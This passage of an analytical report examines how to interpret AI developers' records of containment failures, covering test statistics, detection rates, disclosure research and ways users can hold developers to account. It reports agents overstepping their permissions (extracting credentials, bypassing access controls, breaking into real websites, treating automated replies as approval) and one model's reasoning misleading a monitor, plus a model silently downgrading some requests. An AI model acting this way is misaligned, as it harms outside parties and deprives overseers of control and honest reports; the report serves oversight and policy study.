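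Part of the gap may also come from the automated replies in AISI's simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol never did, and was told to use its best judgement, where a human supervisor might have said no. Astra sometimes took the reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's coding tasks are probably the closest of these tests to the work of the wholesaler with an agent in its accounts department. In one of the flagged cases, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in a database. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from counts on mundane tasks. The review is right that the counts cannot show how a model would behave when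 the stakes are high, but a customer who uses the model for mundane tasks has good reason to want them.

Some failures in these tests depended on others, which makes small differences in failure rates even less reliable. In AISI's July test, one Mythos 5 agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Sol's one bad run might have gone differently if Mythos 5 had not been in the same test.

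Failures at different companies can also have a common cause. Irregular, whose test environment was involved in Anthropic's break-ins, told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration. That model broke into a real website because the site's domain matched the name of the fictional target. Something very similar happened with Opus 4.7. Someone comparing the two companies' histories would count two failures, although one contractor's mistake contributed to both.

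### What three incidents in 141,006 runs can show

Anthropic's original figures give a rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. With only three incidents, the count could by chance be much higher or lower than the true rate would normally produce. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count.

The calculation treats incidents as rare, independent events. If the true rate produced 0.62 incidents on average, the chance of seeing three or more would be 2.5%, and if it produced 8.77, the chance of seeing three or fewer would also be 2.5%. Dividing both numbers by 141,006 runs gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs, so the top of the range is about 14 times the bottom.

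The three incidents took place in six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to 4.3 per 100,000. But those four runs all went wrong because a fictional company shared its name with a real one, so it is better to treat them as one piece of evidence.

The denominator is a bigger problem than the interval. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but a model could break into a real company only if the connection was actually open. If, for illustration, it was open in 1,000 of those runs, three incidents would mean a rate of 300 per 100,000. That is about 140 times higher than the rate across all the reviewed runs, even though the models' behavior would be the same. The right denominator might be smaller still if it included only runs in which the model could not find a permitted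 solution, since models seem more likely to go out of bounds when they are stuck.

Many customers give their agents internet access on purpose, so they want to know how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. Counting the thousands of runs in which it had no opportunity makes the rate look reassuringly low. The 141,006 runs also cover more than one model, so the rate does not describe any particular version.

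The later disclosure of the January break-in raised the number of known incidents to four and the number of runs involved to seven. Dividing four by the original 141,006 gives 2.8 per 100,000, with an interval of about 0.8 to 7. This rate is slightly too high because the denominator leaves out the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, which the first search missed. The new interval overlaps the old one almost entirely, so the discovery is more informative about Anthropic's search than about its models.

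Dividing the same four incidents by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would give less than one per 100 million. That is more than 3,000 times lower than 2.8 per 100,000, even though the models are equally safe in both calculations.

The count also depends on which events qualify, so a developer could truthfully publish several different totals for the same summer. Anthropic's count of four, for example, does not include the nine Mythos 5 runs in AISI's test or milder cases such as the false murder tip.

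### What a clean record can show

Many versions will have no known failures. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how reassuring this should be. If a model completes *n* independent runs without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is because, if each run has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At higher failure rates, a clean record would be less than 5% likely.

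After 1,000 test runs without a containment failure, for example, the failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. A company whose agent does 5,000 tasks a month might then have 15 failures a month, if those tasks were as risky as the tests.

AISI's July test shows that a short clean record is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Five of the seven models had no recorded unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, and a model with the same rate would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without one.

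The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to about 6/*n*. To interpret a clean record, users therefore need both the number of runs reviewed and an estimate of the share of failures the search would have caught.

### How a raw count punishes the careful searcher

In a hypothetical example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each run 100,000 tests, and each company's model has ten containment failures. Alder searches its logs thoroughly and finds nine, while Birch looks only when somebody complains and finds one. Both publish everything they find. A customer who compares the records will conclude that Alder's model is nine times as likely to fail, although the two models are equally safe.

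Confidence intervals would make the mistake worse, because they account for chance but not for undetected failures. Alder's nine failures give an interval of about 4 to 17 per 100,000, which includes the true rate of ten. Birch's one failure gives an interval of about 0.03 to 5.6, which excludes it. A customer who did the arithmetic correctly would therefore be confident in the wrong answer.

Each developer could correct for this by planting known failures in its logs and counting how many its search finds. If Alder's search caught 90% of the planted failures and Birch's caught 10%, dividing each developer's original count by its detection rate would give ten failures for both. AISI similarly estimated how many cases its automated monitor missed in its study of cheating, by checking the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand. It still describes its published rates as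 lower bounds.

Failures are also easier to detect in some models than in others. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the Anthropic monitor. The same monitor would have flagged the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm. A developer that relied on this monitor would record more failures for a model that wrote openly about what it had done than for one that explained the evidence away.

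### What a history reveals about the developer

Besides the number of failures, a history shows how a developer finds them, whom it tells, and what it changes afterwards. These habits may carry over from one version to the next better than a failure rate does, because the company will often use the same staff, search tools and release rules for its next model. Alder's nine entries could therefore count in its favour, since customers can see how quickly it found and fixed each problem, while they can learn very little about Birch's habits from its single entry.

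Anthropic reports that it trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake and says it will not accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models. Someone choosing a later Claude model can learn more from this than from the number of Mythos 5 break-ins, because the next version will involve the same choice between caution and convenience.

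Repairs are harder to judge. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's better test results to training changes it made independently of the break-ins, and it had not been closely tracking this kind of biased reasoning until it investigated them. The results are therefore good news about Mythos 5.1 but weak evidence that Anthropic learns from its incidents. Lower failure rates would be more convincing evidence of a repair if they followed a change the developer made because of an incident, and if the test existed before the change.

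A developer's habits may not be very stable either. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its own agents, but it waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. A customer who judged the company by the first case would have expected much faster notice in the second. These two cases from the same year show that good detection and reporting sometimes don't carry over between versions, though it is plausible that they generally do.

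Past incidents are also useful, whatever the developer's habits, because testers can turn them into scenarios for new models. Anthropic, for example, has added simulations of the summer's incidents to its standard tests before release. A customer can then ask how the new version behaves in the situation where the old one failed, which is more informative than knowing how often the old one failed. AISI, quoted in Help Net Security, says that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing models, but that testers also need to find failures that no previous model has shown.

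### The data that would settle the question

AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour in its July test would be in other contexts or outside testing. Anthropic describes it as an open research problem to build alignment tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use. The dispute between developers and supporters of disclosure therefore needs measurements that nobody has published, covering perhaps a dozen versions from several companies:

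- Failure rates on the same fixed tests for every version, with the customer's safeguards switched on and then off.
- Failures during customers' own use of those versions, under the same definition, and the number of tasks their agents carried out with each kind of access.
- The share of planted failures that the developer's search finds, both in tests and in use.
- How often customers give agents tasks that are impossible or whose limits are unclear. Anthropic does not know how common these conditions are, although its simulated hacking exercise depended on them.

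Comparing versions of a model takes more data when the failure is rarer. At Sol's rate in OpenAI's simulation, 50,000 tasks would produce about 67 serious flags, enough for a useful comparison. A million runs might produce only about 20 break-ins, even at the rate in Anthropic's first review. Developers handle enough tasks to count both kinds of failure. Privacy is the greater obstacle, because a person or program has to examine what customers' agents did. Developers could publish totals for each version without revealing any customer's work, and an outside checker could test the counting method on a sample from customers who agree.

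If the model versions that failed most in tests also failed most in use, test failures would belong prominently in the record that users see. If the two kinds of failure were only weakly related, a record of failures in use and of how the developer responded would serve users better, and test failures would mainly be useful to the people who design tests.

OpenAI could provide a partial answer fairly soon by comparing the flags that Sol and Astra received in its simulation with those they receive when employees use them for the same kind of work. The simulation already uses tasks from OpenAI's staff, and the GPT-6 Astra system card says the company is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

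## Whether published safety records change what people and firms do

An accurate incident history is useful only if people act on it. Opponents of disclosure to users expect users to ignore the information, while supporters expect disclosure to make customers and developers more careful. Researchers have tested similar expectations in studies of disclosure involving software licences, restaurants, heart surgeons and polluting factories.

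Publishing a safety record can change behaviour in several ways. Customers may read the record and change what they buy or use. Journalists, investors and corporate buyers may act on it, which can protect people who never read it. The firm may also improve before anyone reacts, because its managers expect bad publicity. Studies of readership test only the first of these effects, so low readership doesn't by itself make a record pointless.

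### How many people read what companies publish

The most detailed evidence on whether people read disclosures concerns software licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 45,091 American households' browsing on the sites of 66 software companies in January 2007. On every site, customers could open the licence before buying but did not have to. At most 0.17% of shoppers at retail companies opened one, under every definition of a shopper they tried. The median reader spent 29 seconds on a document that would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies and again reports one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers.

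Shoppers were more likely to open the licence agreements of small companies and companies offering free downloads, perhaps because they trusted them less. Customers might similarly be more likely to read an incident history when they have a reason to be suspicious, such as news of a break-in.

Some economists argue that an "informed minority" of customers who read the terms carefully can protect everyone else. If enough customers leave when the terms are bad, a seller that cannot tell them from the rest must offer good terms to everyone. A simple calculation shows how large this minority must be. Suppose the seller earns a profit of *m* per sale, better terms would cost it *k* per sale, and a share *s* of customers would leave over bad terms while the others never notice them. With bad terms, the seller earns (1 − *s*) × *m* per potential customer. With good terms, it keeps every customer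 but earns only *m* − *k* from each. Good terms are therefore more profitable only if *s* is greater than *k*/*m*.

If 0.2% of customers are informed, a seller that earns $100 per sale would spend at most 20 cents per customer on better terms. Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost of one favourable term, maintenance and support, from what software companies charge for it separately, typically about 20% of the product's price. They concluded that a seller would do better to lose every informed customer than to include maintenance and support, and that this would probably hold even if informed customers were ten or a hundred times as common. They did not conclude that licences are unfair, because a company may offer reasonable terms to protect its reputation.

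For an AI developer, *s* should measure the share of profit at risk, which may be much larger than the share of customers. A bank that runs thousands of agents is worth far more to the developer than one person with a chat app, and is more likely to employ somebody who reads incident reports. If customers who provided a tenth of a developer's profit threatened to leave, the developer could afford to spend up to a tenth of its profit on satisfying them. Consumers would benefit only if the developer made the improvement for everyone, and it might instead give stricter safeguards only to the bank.

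Making a document easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms favoured the seller as when they didn't.

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested whether people would notice terms nobody should accept by asking 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. Everyone had to go through the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the median student spent 14 seconds on them. As a result, 98% missed clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the US National Security Agency and claimed their first-born child as payment. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*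 (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which about 83% of 500 Americans aged 50 or over accepted terms that asked for a kidney or other "redundant organ".

The older participants thought they were reviewing a website before its launch, and the researchers had told them they could delete their accounts afterwards. These participants had less reason to read carefully than someone about to give an agent access to a bank account. The terms were also more than 4,700 words long. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against putting an incident history in the terms of service, but much weaker evidence against a one-sentence notice inside the product.

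*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant hygiene scores in San Francisco, reports that posting the city's scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with restaurants that scored better. Adding an alert that appeared only for restaurants with poor scores reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert also became less likely to earn another. People who ignore a long contract may therefore respond to a short warning that appears while they are choosing. It helps that diners can easily go somewhere else, which is harder for a company that relies on an AI agent.

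### How people interpret silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that customers should treat a company's silence as bad news. Suppose that every developer knows its model's safety score, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that each score is equally common. A developer may publish its score or stay silent, but it may not lie.

1. If nobody published, customers would assume that a silent developer had the average score of 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 would therefore gain by publishing.
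2. Silence would then imply a score between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too.
3. The remaining silent developers would have a 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish.
4. Only developers with the worst score would stay silent, and customers would correctly assume that a silent developer had a 1.

If customers reasoned like this, the law would only need to forbid false statements, because competition would force out the rest of the information.

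*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. As the theory predicts, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. On average, senders predicted the receivers' reactions accurately, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions.

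The receivers kept making this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Users of AI models rarely get such feedback. If a developer conceals a failure and no outsider discovers it, customers never learn that they were wrong to be reassured by the developer's silence.

The game was also simpler than a real market, because receivers knew that every sender had a number to disclose. A customer who sees an empty incident history cannot tell whether the developer searched its logs and found nothing, found something and concealed it, or never searched. Even a perfectly logical customer could not assume the worst, so the theory gives little reason to think voluntary disclosure will be enough. This is another reason for a register to show how many test runs the developer reviewed.

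### When mandatory disclosure fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that governments should expect very little from requiring firms to give people information. Legislators first have to identify the right information, and firms have to assemble it and present it clearly. People then have to notice it, understand it and use it well in a decision they may never have faced before. A failure at any stage can make the disclosure useless. People also receive far more disclosures than they could study. The two law professors found several hundred statutes requiring disclosures in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

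One harm they have in mind is that disclosure can displace better regulation. For example, a legislature might require a warning about agents that exceed their permissions and then feel less need to require safeguards that would stop those agents.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notice that the law requires an expert firm to give an inexperienced customer. They do not claim that information never helps people decide. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on notices as consumers' main protection against containment failures. It applies less to a company whose security staff compare models professionally, and hardly at all to a journalist or researcher who goes looking for the record.

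Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, began as sceptics too, but after examining 18 disclosure policies they concluded that some were clearly effective. Successful policies provided facts that people wanted, at a time and place where they could act on them. Firms then had to notice the change in people's behaviour and respond by reducing the risk. The researchers call this sequence an "action cycle", and they describe information as "embedded" when it has become part of the decisions that people and firms routinely make. They graded eight American policies on this basis:

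| Information disclosed | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in firms' decisions | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | High | High | High |
| Restaurant hygiene grades, Los Angeles | High | High | High |
| Mortgage lending | Moderate to high, with help from third parties | Low in ordinary business; high in mergers | High |
| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderate |
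| Factories' toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Low for workers; moderate for manufacturers choosing suppliers | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Results of heart surgery | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Plant closures and mass layoffs | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The row on workplace chemicals is especially relevant because supporters of a right to know can cite that rule as a precedent. Manufacturers choosing between suppliers used the information more than the workers who handled the chemicals did. A business choosing between AI models is in a similar position to those manufacturers, so it might use an incident history even if most of its employees never looked at it.

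These grades are the researchers' own judgements, and the studies they reviewed had conflicting results for several policies. Some of the heart surgery studies, for example, found real improvements. The high grade for restaurants is based on a study whose most striking result is now in serious doubt.

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) add in *Targeting Transparency* that governments should consider other tools when experts have no agreed way to measure a risk or cannot communicate it clearly. This counts against publishing a single failure rate for each AI model, since testers still measure failures in very different ways. The objection is weaker for a plain account of one serious incident, which a customer can understand without comparing rates.

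### Customers' choices: restaurants and heart surgeons

Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in January 1998. In a study published in 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5% afterwards. Before the grades, a restaurant's score made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards an A grade raised revenue by about 5%. They found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that Daniel Ho's team identified.

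*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used 26 years of hospital data, where the original study used five. The longer series showed that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state in the years before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. They also fell sharply in neighbouring counties without grades, where the original method produced the same apparent effect. When the researchers corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

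In reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their original comparison with the rest of the state. But they report that the decline in Los Angeles is not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California, which is the fairer comparison if the outbreak caused much of the decline. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note in an earlier version of their re-analysis that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. It is therefore unknown whether the grades prevented illness.

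The re-analysis did not examine the original findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. They suggest that customers can reward a good record and that firms will respond. They do not show that the underlying risk fell, because a restaurant can improve its score by focusing on what inspectors check. An AI developer could likewise reduce the number of entries in its incident history without making its models safer.

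Before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, restaurants with good scores did not advertise them, although the theory of silence predicts that they would. Jin later studied this problem in the laboratory.

Heart surgery is a harder test because the stakes are much higher and the choice is more difficult. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery. Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, surveyed 474 patients who had had the surgery in Pennsylvania. Only 12% had heard of the state's report beforehand. Fewer than 1% both knew their hospital's or surgeon's rating and said it had influenced their choice. Patients with serious heart disease may have little time to compare surgeons, and few have had to do so before.

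The surgeons paid more attention to the reports. In an earlier survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who doubted the adjustment could protect his rating by turning away the riskiest patients.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used national Medicare records to compare elderly heart patients in the two states that published reports with those elsewhere. They found that the reports helped match patients with suitable hospitals but also led doctors and hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery. On balance, spending rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. The researchers limit this conclusion to the short run.

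More favourable evidence comes from New York's own analysts, who found that the state's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. However, this figure covers only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turned away people who were sicker than the records showed, the rate would have fallen even without better care. Dranove's team avoided this problem by also counting heart patients who did not have surgery.

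An AI developer could also select its cases, by giving its agents easier tests or stopping tests before the agents become stuck. Publishing the length and difficulty of the tests would help people notice this, and requiring developers to run a fixed set of difficult tests would make it harder.

### Intermediaries and the expectation of publicity

Data-breach laws require companies to notify the people at risk directly. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states that adopted such laws at different times between 2002 and 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The notices may have prompted people to watch their accounts, or companies may have protected their data better to avoid having to send notices. The estimate does not separate these two effects. It also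 relies on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which many victims never file.

Wei and Heim cite a study of reports to state attorneys general that found a larger fall, of 10.1%. The two studies measured different kinds of complaint, and individuals generally received letters too, so the larger fall does not show that telling regulators works better than telling the people affected. Together, the studies suggest that it may be worth doing both.

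The Toxics Release Inventory, the public database of factory emissions that Congress created in 1986, seems to have worked mainly through intermediaries. Reported emissions fell by more than 40% in roughly its first decade, though part of the drop came from other environmental rules and from some companies changing how they estimated their emissions. Local residents may have contributed little. In a 2003 study of Massachusetts, Bui and Mayer found that the published figures had almost no effect on house prices. If buyers had used the information, prices near the dirtiest factories should have fallen.

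Investors reacted quickly when the US government first released figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, its database of industrial pollution, in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. People living near their factories could have benefited without knowing that the database existed.

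Journalists and other intermediaries can also misread a safety record. Fung and colleagues describe how journalists ranked factories by the weight of chemicals they released and named the "worst" polluters, although a small quantity of one chemical can be more dangerous than tonnes of another. These rankings encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases when they should have focused on toxicity and people's exposure. Journalists who ranked AI developers by their number of published incidents would make a similar mistake.

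Weil and colleagues report that when the government required chemical companies to disclose their emissions, some began reducing them before the press and public had responded. They describe similar behaviour among water suppliers, which is particularly good evidence that some firms change before outsiders react, because most households cannot switch to another supplier.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule required annual reports on water quality. The larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%. Customers could complain to the supplier or to local politicians, but they could not switch suppliers. The managers may simply not have wanted to admit a violation to every household in town.

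This is probably the best reason to think an AI incident history could be useful even if few people read it. The effect depends on managers knowing in advance that a failure will appear under their company's name. The annual reports that California, New York and Illinois plan to publish will be anonymised, so they will create very little of this pressure. Named entries would create more, though fear of publicity may also discourage developers from searching for failures. The water suppliers could not avoid looking as easily, because the law required them to test their water regularly.

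### Evidence from AI developers and their customers

None of these studies measured how people respond to an AI developer's incident history. Events in 2026 provide some evidence of how other developers respond, since OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own test records within days. But this is a single case with nothing to compare it to.

Customers' reactions are harder to observe from outside. A developer's total sales would be a poor guide, because they can keep growing for other reasons while cautious customers leave. OpenAI and Anthropic also announced break-ins within ten days of each other, so a customer worried about one had less reason to move to the other. Many customers may have stayed but withdrawn an agent's access to their email or payments, which would be a sensible use of the information but would not appear in sales figures.

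Developers have better data, because they can count how many customers cancelled, restricted an agent's permissions, or opened a system card or an incident report. They should compare customers whose agents had access to important systems with those who used only a chatbot, since a useful disclosure ought to affect the first group more. Page visits would still overstate readership. Bakos and colleagues found hardly any readers of licences, even though they counted anyone who kept one open for more than a second.

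Surveys about trust would be easier to run than studies of what users do, but less informative. In one American survey that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. When the two researchers gave people in the same age group a policy to read, almost 78% skipped it. Users who say they would abandon a model after a break-in may be just as wrong about what they would do.

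An experiment inside a product would provide more convincing evidence. A developer could send every affected customer the same facts about an incident but randomly vary the format. Some customers would see a sentence when they next gave an agent new access, while others would get an email with a link to the full entry. The developer could then compare how many in each group restricted their agents. The restaurant results suggest the sentence would work better, because customers would see it while deciding whether to give the agent access. Business customers would need a separate experiment, since the employee who sees a notice may have no authority to change what the agent can do.

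## How users could hold a developer to account

Bad publicity can push a developer to improve, but people who read about a failure may still be unable to make the developer answer for it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A court is a forum in this sense, but a newspaper's readers are not, because a company has no duty to reply to them.

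Most users can hold a developer to account only in part. Someone who reads about a break-in can judge the developer and cancel her subscription, but she cannot make it answer her questions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a disappointing firm "exit" and complaining to it "voice". A firm may not learn why customers are leaving unless they complain, but it can ignore complaints if it has nothing to lose.

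Users have at least eight ways to leave, complain or get someone else to act:

| Means | What users need to know | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Whether their version failed, and whether a rival's is better | Anyone with an acceptable alternative | A less capable model; rebuilding tools around it |
| Public complaint | What the developer did, in enough detail to criticise it | Anyone, but mainly experts and people with an audience | Time |
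| Boycott | A clear grievance, and a demand the developer could meet | Consumers with an organiser | Going without the product; years of campaigning |
| Contract terms | Which failures to ask about before signing | Large businesses and public bodies | Lawyers; sometimes the deal itself |
| Complaint to an authority | What the developer promised and what happened | Anyone | Little for the user |
| Lawsuit | Evidence of a legal wrong and usually of a loss | People who have lost something; some organisations | Legal fees and years of waiting |
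| Share ownership | How incidents could affect the company, and who controls it | Anyone who can buy shares | The shares; a campaign to win other investors' votes |
| Voting | The industry's general record and the candidates' plans | Adult citizens | Little, but elections are infrequent |

### Leaving, and what it costs

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the White House ordered a ban on any foreign national using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration this caused among technology and security companies. Camille Stewart Gloster, a consultant and former White House cyber official, said many of those with access to Mythos had been using it to look for flaws and test their defences. Within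 two days, more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, had asked the administration to lift the ban.

The suspension is good evidence that customers value having the best model, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to switch to another one. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. A wholesaler that had run its accounts through an agent for a year would have to rewrite its instructions, reset permissions, reconnect its suppliers' websites and check the new agent's work. But a customer who chooses to leave can plan the move, which Anthropic's customers could not do.

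When a government punishes a developer by taking a model off the market, it also harms the people who rely on that model, and they may then lobby on the developer's behalf. After a containment failure, a regulator could avoid this by restricting what agents may do while leaving the model available for other work.

Hirschman also saw that exit can be weak when every firm in an industry has the same defect, because unhappy customers may simply trade places. One customer could have left Anthropic over the Mythos 5 break-in while another left a competitor for Anthropic over the Hugging Face incident, and neither company would have lost any revenue. Switching puts pressure on developers only if customers can tell which of them handles failures better.

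### Complaining in public

Users got a much quicker result from a complaint about Fable 5 in the same week. Readers of the 319-page system card that Anthropic had published with the model found that Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. A researcher using it to build her own AI model might get answers from a less capable model without knowing.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the criticism that then came from AI researchers and other users. Some objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access.

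The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". But Anthropic kept the restriction, citing national security and its terms, which forbid customers to use its models to create competing AI systems.

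Users therefore won the right to be told, but not the access that some of them wanted. They knew to complain only because Anthropic had disclosed the practice, since a weaker model's answer looks much like an ordinary bad answer. The critics were also unusually well placed, because they understood a long technical document, had an audience, and in many cases could take their work to a competitor. Earlier that month, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which probably made it more eager to end the dispute.

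The concession was also easy to make, because telling a customer which model answered her is far easier than retraining a model whose reasoning discounts evidence that its targets are real. The reversal is therefore a better precedent for demanding information about containment failures than for demanding that a developer prevent them. It was only partial accountability by Bovens's definition, because Anthropic chose to explain itself and nobody could have compelled it to.

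A boycott combines complaint with the threat of leaving. In 1977, American campaigners began one against Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries. They called it off in 1984, after the company agreed to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code, but resumed it in 1988 because they believed Nestlé was breaking its promise. In a 2008 study of American boycotts, the sociologist Brayden King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted heavy media attention.

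A boycott over containment failures would need a specific demand, such as that the developer submit every serious incident to an outside checker. If the demand were only "make agents safe", the organisers could not tell when they had won. They would also need an ongoing public record to check whether the developer had kept its word.

### Terms that large customers can demand

A contract can require a developer to give a customer explanations that it doesn't owe other users. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives banks and insurers some help with this by requiring certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. The supplier must help when an incident affects its service. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service, and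 must accept inspections and audits.

These terms let a bank question its supplier, but they mainly protect the service the bank receives. If a model escaped during a test and the service kept running normally, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. A bank that wanted to hear about such events would need to name them in the contract. The contract could require notice within two weeks of any serious containment failure involving the version the bank uses or a closely related model, and let the bank leave without penalty if the developer missed the deadline. Contracts of this size are usually private, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers have accepted similar terms.

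Large customers can also use their power to demand less caution. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of War wanted full access to Claude. Anthropic refused because the proposed language would have allowed the department to use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which limited military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products. This was a far heavier consequence than an ordinary subscriber could impose, but the department imposed it because Anthropic had kept a limit in place.

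### Complaints to public authorities

A complaint to a consumer authority costs almost nothing, and the authority can demand documents that a customer would never get. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced parental controls and other safety changes within days. Two days after that announcement, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had met the company's lawyers that week, sent a letter demanding more information about its precautions.

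The timing suggests that pressure worked, but it came from the lawsuit, the officials and the press at the same time. The two attorneys general also had unusual leverage because they could have complicated or halted OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Families had their own evidence. KTVU's *Mothers plead for AG Bonta to reign in ChatGPT* reports that one mother who met California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had found records of her son's last four hours with the chatbot. A customer worried about a break-in during a test has nothing comparable to show an official, because the developer holds the logs.

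California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring.

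The investigation has already revealed a figure that users did not have. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, by the state's count, the company had made 27 such incidents public. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public record covered only about a third of them.

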